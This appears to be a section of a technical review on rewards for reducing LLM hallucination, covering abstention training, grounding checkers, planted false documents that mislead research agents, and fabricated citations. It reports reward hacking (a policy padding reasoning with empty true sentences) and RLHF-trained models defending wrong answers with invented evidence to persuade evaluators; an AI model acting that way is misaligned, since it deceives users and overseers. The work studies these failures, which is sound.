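The model learned to abstain sooner than it learned to answer correctly. While a second model was training, its rate of wrong answers on TriviaQA fell sharply within the first 40 steps, and its accuracy rose substantially only after that. Whether the model abstained also depended on the prompt. In one experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions and half did not. When the test prompts left out this instruction, the model recognized none of the unanswerable questions. The researchers recommend putting the instruction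 in the system prompt, the standing directions a developer gives a model.

For long answers, they used an all-or-nothing reward for supported claims, with a penalty of up to 0.2 for answers with little information. Qwen3-4B's LongFact answers went from about 20.3 correct and 2.3 wrong claims to 14.3 correct and 0.4 wrong. Losing six correct claims to avoid about two wrong ones would lower the score under Huang and colleagues' utility, where an exact claim gains 1 if correct and loses 1 if wrong. Adding a bonus for more claims made the answers longer but less accurate.

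### Abstaining when the passages fall short

A model that works from passages has to judge the evidence as well as its own knowledge. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train this judgment directly in *GRACE*. They made sure that the passages in half of the training examples contained the evidence for the answer. In the other half, they replaced that evidence with related but unhelpful passages. The model must either quote the evidence and answer, or declare that the evidence is insufficient. If it declares the evidence insufficient, it may still offer an answer from memory, with a warning.

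The reward has three stages. A correctly formatted output earns 0.5, and the right choice between the two paths adds 1. On the evidence path, the model can earn more for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer. An answer from memory earns nothing extra for being correct.

The stages imply a threshold. If the evidence is sufficient with probability $q$, and the model expects a further reward of $k$ for its quotation and answer when it is, then taking the evidence path pays more when

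$$q>\frac{1}{2+k}.$$

With $k=0$ the threshold is 50 percent, and with $k=1$ it is 33 percent. The extra reward for good answers therefore makes the model slightly more likely to answer.

The table compares versions of Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages. ARENA and TrustAlign are earlier training methods.

| Method | Right when the evidence was there | Admitted the gap when it wasn't |
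|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| TrustAlign | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% |

ARENA's reward does not account for missing evidence, and the model trained on it often made up an answer. TrustAlign made the model decline to answer almost every question. GRACE avoided both extremes, but its improvement over prompting was modest in this respect. On questions about scientific papers, it raised the share of cases in which the model admitted that evidence was missing from 42.2 to 74.9 percent, while correct answers fell from 78.8 to 74.3 percent. For Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on HotpotQA, training instead raised correct answers from 27.4 to 88.9 percent and lowered admissions of missing evidence from 89.2 to 44.6 percent. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

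GRACE gives no extra reward for a less specific answer that the evidence supports. If a user asks for the day of the signing and the passage gives only the decade, the evidence is insufficient to answer the question. GRACE rewards the model for saying so, but gives nothing extra for adding that the signing took place in the 1980s. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to attach a confidence to each claim in a long answer, so that it can leave out a doubtful date and still say that the signing took place in Geneva. The model will still omit the decade unless it has also learned to offer a less precise claim before dropping the date.

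## Errors that the checker does not see

A policy that has learned to give no more detail than its evidence supports will write "in the 1980s" when the passage gives only the decade. If the passage wrongly gives the 1970s, the policy will write "in the 1970s" and still receive the full grounding reward.

### Sources that support a false answer

Menick and colleagues ran into this problem with GopherCite, a system that supports each answer with a quotation. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Raters who saw the answers with their quotations marked 59.3 percent of them plausible and supported. In a separate task, raters compared the same answers, without quotations, to TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers and judged only 22.4 percent true. At least 36.9 percent of the answers were therefore rated plausible and supported but not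 true.

GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The rating data used in training hadn't dealt with slogans or fiction, and the raters' comments suggest that they could see the claims weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues also blame the format, which requires a supporting quote. Few pages state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so GopherCite has little to quote for a true answer. When a debunking article existed, GopherCite used it and correctly answered that people use all of their brain.

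Plain Gopher, which gave no quotations, was right 31.0 percent of the time, more often than GopherCite, but about a third of its true answers were uninformative. On this test, learning to quote evidence made almost no difference to the share of answers that were both true and informative, which was 21.2 percent for Gopher and 22.2 percent for GopherCite.

A normal-looking page that is wrong is a more common danger than a trick question. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents on 100 tasks built around this danger. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of business records lead to Brindle Components, though no single record names it as the answer. The researchers then add one short trade-press review to the searchable collection, which names Orison Fabrication instead.

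That one document lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 81.7 to 15.7 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 96.3 to 26.0 percent and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 88.7 to 1.0 percent. Most of the new errors repeated the planted answer. Further tests with GPT-5.4, each run once, give some idea of why:

| Condition | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original records only | 81 |
| False document added | 12 |
| The same, with a general instruction to verify evidence | 28 |
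| The same, with an instruction to check summaries against records | 64 to 67 |
| False document rewritten as an anonymous forum post | 35 |
| False document added, and a true report replaces one set of records | 63 |
| False document and all the records supplied without a search | 91 |

GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every run that included the false document. But it made 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1, and it found a complete set of records in only 16 runs instead of 45. Evidently it often stopped looking because it already had something that read like an answer. The false claim was no more persuasive when presented as an official audit report than as a trade review.

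The design favors the false answer, because only that answer appears in plain words. The score of 63 with a true report suggests agents would do better on facts that many pages state outright.

Most citation rewards would give a full score to an answer that names Orison and cites the review, because the review exists, it supports the claim, and the agent took the claim from it. To reject the answer, the checker would have to combine the records itself, about 16 for each question. GPT-5.4's score of 91 shows that a model can usually do this when given all the records, but reading that much for every sampled answer would take too much compute for most training runs.

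Rewarding answers that no page contradicts, as Chen, Asai and colleagues do, doesn't settle conflicts between pages. Suppose one page dates a treaty to 14 March 1987 and another to 15 March. A strict verifier would fail both dates, including the correct one, because each contradicts one of the pages. An answer that left out the day would pass. That is a reasonable result when the sources are equally good, but a poor one when one of them is the treaty itself.

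Long reports have the same weakness. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted documents that supported a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks. They tested two open agent systems, each with three models, and Gemini Deep Research. On average, 54.7 percent of reports endorsed the false conclusion as their own when one document was planted, compared with none when no document was planted. Placing the document first or last in the search results made little difference, and adding more documents had no consistent effect.

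The three models that ran the open systems had also helped to vet the documents. When asked directly and given a search tool, they and two other models judged every document misleading. This unanimity is partly a result of selection, since Zhu and colleagues kept only documents on which all five models agreed. But when the task was to write a report, the three models often adopted the conclusions of documents they had judged misleading.

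A developer could also have the checker judge whether a page is believable, a test that grounding rewards mostly omit. In a related defense, Zhu and colleagues had a second agent verify each finished report claim by claim, which reduced the number of false conclusions but didn't eliminate them. That agent searched the same collection, which still contained the planted document.

Menick and colleagues think a list of trusted sites wouldn't solve the problem, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every question. They suggest having a second model look for evidence against each claim. The second model could also catch cherry-picked quotations, such as one from a study that other researchers had failed to reproduce.

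### Reasoning before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but most of the rewards described so far score only the answer. Sim and colleagues found that the answer can contradict the reasoning. They asked one of their models to use search results to identify who had scored the most goals in world football. The model compared two candidates in its reasoning and chose Josef Bican, with 805 goals, but in its answer it apologized and said that it couldn't find the information in the search results.

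This is a wrong refusal, not a fabrication. If the search results hadn't contained the answer, the same refusal would have earned the full reward, even though the model had just arrived at a name and a number in its reasoning. A model that recognizes missing evidence gets the same reward as one that has only learned when refusals tend to be rewarded.

Sim and colleagues added a reward for consistency, based on a small entailment model's estimate of whether the reasoning supported the decision to answer or refuse. Agreement between reasoning and decision improved by an average of 8 percent, but the overall score, which averages correctness, refusals and citations, fell by 1.2 percent and got worse in five of six settings. Agreement also doesn't show that an answer is grounded, because a model that invents the date 14 March 1987 in its reasoning and repeats it in its answer is still consistent.

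In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning against the source text instead. They studied small models, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, that answered questions about a supplied text. On questions about news articles, 67.4 percent of the answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model were faithful to the text, but only 6 percent of its chains of reasoning were free of unfaithful sentences. The second measure is strict because one unfaithful sentence is enough to fail a chain. Even if the text supported four sentences in five, only about 7 percent of 12-sentence chains would pass. When the researchers counted only the sentences that mattered most to the answer, 39 percent of chains passed.

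An error in the reasoning can lead to a wrong answer later, even if the first answer is right. Suppose the model reasons that both parliaments ratified the treaty in Geneva, which the passage doesn't say, and correctly answers that the governments signed it there. If the next user asks where the ratification took place, the model may answer Geneva. Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions that targeted such unfaithful steps. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59 percent of them and a Qwen model to 49 percent. These rates overstate the everyday risk, because the researchers generated five questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors.

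FaithRL gives every token of the response a reward of −1 if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, each sentence of the reasoning gets 1 if a checker rates it faithful to the passage and −1 if not. The checker is a version of HHEM, the small entailment model. When the checker flags a sentence as unfaithful, the policy also goes back to the previous sentence and continues again from there. GRPO can then compare two chains that differ only from that point on.

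The policy soon learned to exploit the sentence reward by writing true sentences that added nothing. Nie and colleagues therefore find the earlier sentence most similar to each new one. If the similarity exceeds 0.9, the new sentence loses 0.2, and the penalty grows by 0.2 each time the policy returns to the same earlier sentence. A policy that keeps restating that the governments signed in Geneva receives 1 for the first statement, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and nothing from the fifth repetition on. A second penalty applies to repeated strings of words.

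The table gives averages over five question sets. Accuracy measures word overlap with the reference answer.

| Model | Faithful answers: before / answer-only reward / FaithRL | Accuracy: before / answer-only reward / FaithRL |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 77.3 / 79.8 | 44.9 / 38.7 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 80.0 / 83.5 | 60.2 / 63.7 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 81.8 / 91.5 | 69.3 / 69.9 / 73.7 |

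According to the paper, rewarding only the answer makes answers more faithful while the reasoning gets worse. This happened with the DeepSeek model on the news questions, but in both Qwen models the answers became less faithful too. The DeepSeek model's accuracy also fell under a reward for accuracy, even on the question set that supplied part of its training data, so that baseline may have trained badly. The answer-only reward made both models tested on the hostile questions more robust to them, though FaithRL helped more. The DeepSeek model answered 40.5 percent of these questions faithfully before training, 52.9 percent with the answer-only reward and 65.5 percent with FaithRL.

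The evidence that FaithRL improves the reasoning itself is stronger, because a different model, Qwen3-32B, judged the reasoning. When the DeepSeek model answered the news questions correctly, the share of unfaithful sentences in its reasoning fell from 21.0 to 7.5 percent. The step of going back and trying again seems to have mattered most. Without it, average faithfulness was 67.2 percent, hardly better than before training, while removing the penalty for redundant sentences lowered average faithfulness only to 77.9 percent.

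These experiments don't show that the written reasoning produced the answer. A policy rewarded for faithful sentences could learn to summarize the passage and still take the date from memory. Nie and colleagues also didn't test larger models, which may respond differently.

### New topics and other checkers

A policy trained against one checker may learn to satisfy that checker on the kinds of questions it was trained on. *Mask-DPO*, which labels individual sentences, is a useful test because its researchers changed first the checker and then the topic. They trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) with labels from the checker ANAH-v2.

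| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, scored by ANAH-v2 | 49.2% | 77.5% |
| The same questions, scored by FActScore | 19.4% | 25.6% |
| Biographies, scored by FActScore | 30.3% | 39.4% |

On the new questions, the share of sentences that ANAH-v2 rejected fell by more than half, but the share of facts that FActScore marked wrong fell by only about 8 percent. The researchers conclude that the policy hadn't seriously exploited its checker, since both shares fell. But a developer who saw only the ANAH-v2 result would expect a far bigger improvement than FActScore shows. FActScore was built for biographies and may be unreliable on other questions, so the true gain could lie anywhere between the two.

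The training data included no biographies, so the last row is evidence that the benefit carries over to a new kind of question. Part of the benefit came from stating fewer facts. The average number of wrong facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

Such training seems to carry over better to topics close to those it covered. With the same number of preference pairs, adding new topics helped the model more than adding questions about old ones, and the topics nearest to those in the test helped most. This is encouraging for a developer who knows what users will ask, but it is weaker evidence about the obscure subjects on which models invent the most.

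Sim and colleagues tested their citation reward on ExpertQA, whose questions were not in the training data. The overall score improved for all three models that reason before answering, for example from 42.2 to 52.6 for Qwen3-8B. Of the versions that answer directly, Qwen3-8B rose from 39.1 to 60.9, but Qwen3-4B fell from 38.1 to 35.2 and Llama 3.1 from 39.6 to 30.2. After training, the Llama model answered every question, including those it should have declined. The paper's text reports gains in five of six settings for the direct versions, but that count covers only the Qwen models, and including Llama's three settings makes it six of nine.

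Conversations are harder still. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with follow-up questions from a second model. Hallucinations became more frequent in later turns as the models built on their own earlier errors. Most of the rewards in the earlier sections score a single answer to a single prompt, so they do not train a policy to withdraw a date that it invented two answers ago. A checker that accepts the conversation so far as evidence would even count that date as supported.

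Human judges could settle whether a gain is real, but few projects use them. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say they left out human validation because of its cost, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 250 answers from before training and 250 from after would have cost $2,000, which seems modest for a project that trained on 72 GPUs. But technical answers cost much more to check. Fan and colleagues' two annotators needed about 10 hours for ten answers to research questions, because they had to understand the papers first.

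Human approval doesn't prove that an answer is correct either. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on ordinary preference rewards and gave evaluators a few minutes to judge each output. Training made the models better at convincing the evaluators but not at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on questions about long texts and by 18.3 percent on programming problems. Some models defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. Raters with little time can therefore miss the same errors as the checker, and finding those errors takes slower, source-by-source reading of the kind Fan and colleagues paid for.

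### Systems in use

Public products give some idea of how much fabrication remains after their developers' efforts to prevent it. The simplest audit tests whether cited web addresses exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 10.7 percent of the addresses cited by two deep research agents were fabricated, compared with 4.8 percent for eight models with ordinary web search.

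The average for the agents mostly reflects one product. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent gave 113 web addresses per question, of which 13.3 percent were fabricated, or about 15 in a typical report. OpenAI's agent gave 41, of which 3.5 percent were fabricated, or between one and two per report. Another 6.6 percent of OpenAI's addresses didn't open, mostly because they led to old pages that had since disappeared. One explanation suggested in the audit is that the agents blend the addresses of pages they have read, but this can't be confirmed from outside.

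A program can easily look up an address, so developers could remove most of these errors without any training. Invented details attributed to a real source are harder to catch. Fan and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but described the set as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper stresses that the answers should not change over time.

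To find such errors, their judge reads the relevant parts of the cited source's full text, including PDFs. A claim fails if either the reference or the content is wrong. By this standard, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested, hallucinated about 30 percent of its claims with web search and about 60 percent without it. Anthropic has since replaced that model with stronger ones.

The judge agreed with the human annotators on 97.0 percent of references but only 87.9 percent of content. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5 percent of content. SAFE, which reads only search snippets, agreed with them on 81.8 percent. Rewards that rely on snippets are therefore weakest at detecting content errors, the same kind that remain when models use web search.

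The choice of questions can greatly change the measured hallucination rate. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of around 1 percent hallucination on LongFact for the GPT-5 family without web access. On their own questions, GPT-5.2 with web search was wrong about 30 percent of the time. Both figures can be accurate, because LongFact covers well-documented subjects and doesn't require citations. A low rate on LongFact isn't evidence about niche legal or medical questions.

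Leading models also differ in how often they guess. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with the AA-Omniscience test. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

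These rates leave out the questions that a model gets right, so they aren't the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 59 percent of the rest gives about six wrong answers, while one that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrong on 11 percent of the rest gives about seven. The rate fairly measures how readily a model abstains, which matters most to users whose questions are near the limit of what a model can answer.

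A low error rate doesn't show that a model was trained with a better reward, because the models also differ in size, training data, reasoning effort and instructions, and a developer can make a model abstain more often by changing the prompt. Laboratories' own documents don't isolate the reward's effect either. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025), the safety report released with the model, lists reducing factual hallucinations as a focus of training and reports error rates, but it doesn't give the reward. To find out what a reward contributes, a developer has to train the same starting model more than once and change only the reward, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did when they switched the terms for detail and relevance on and off.
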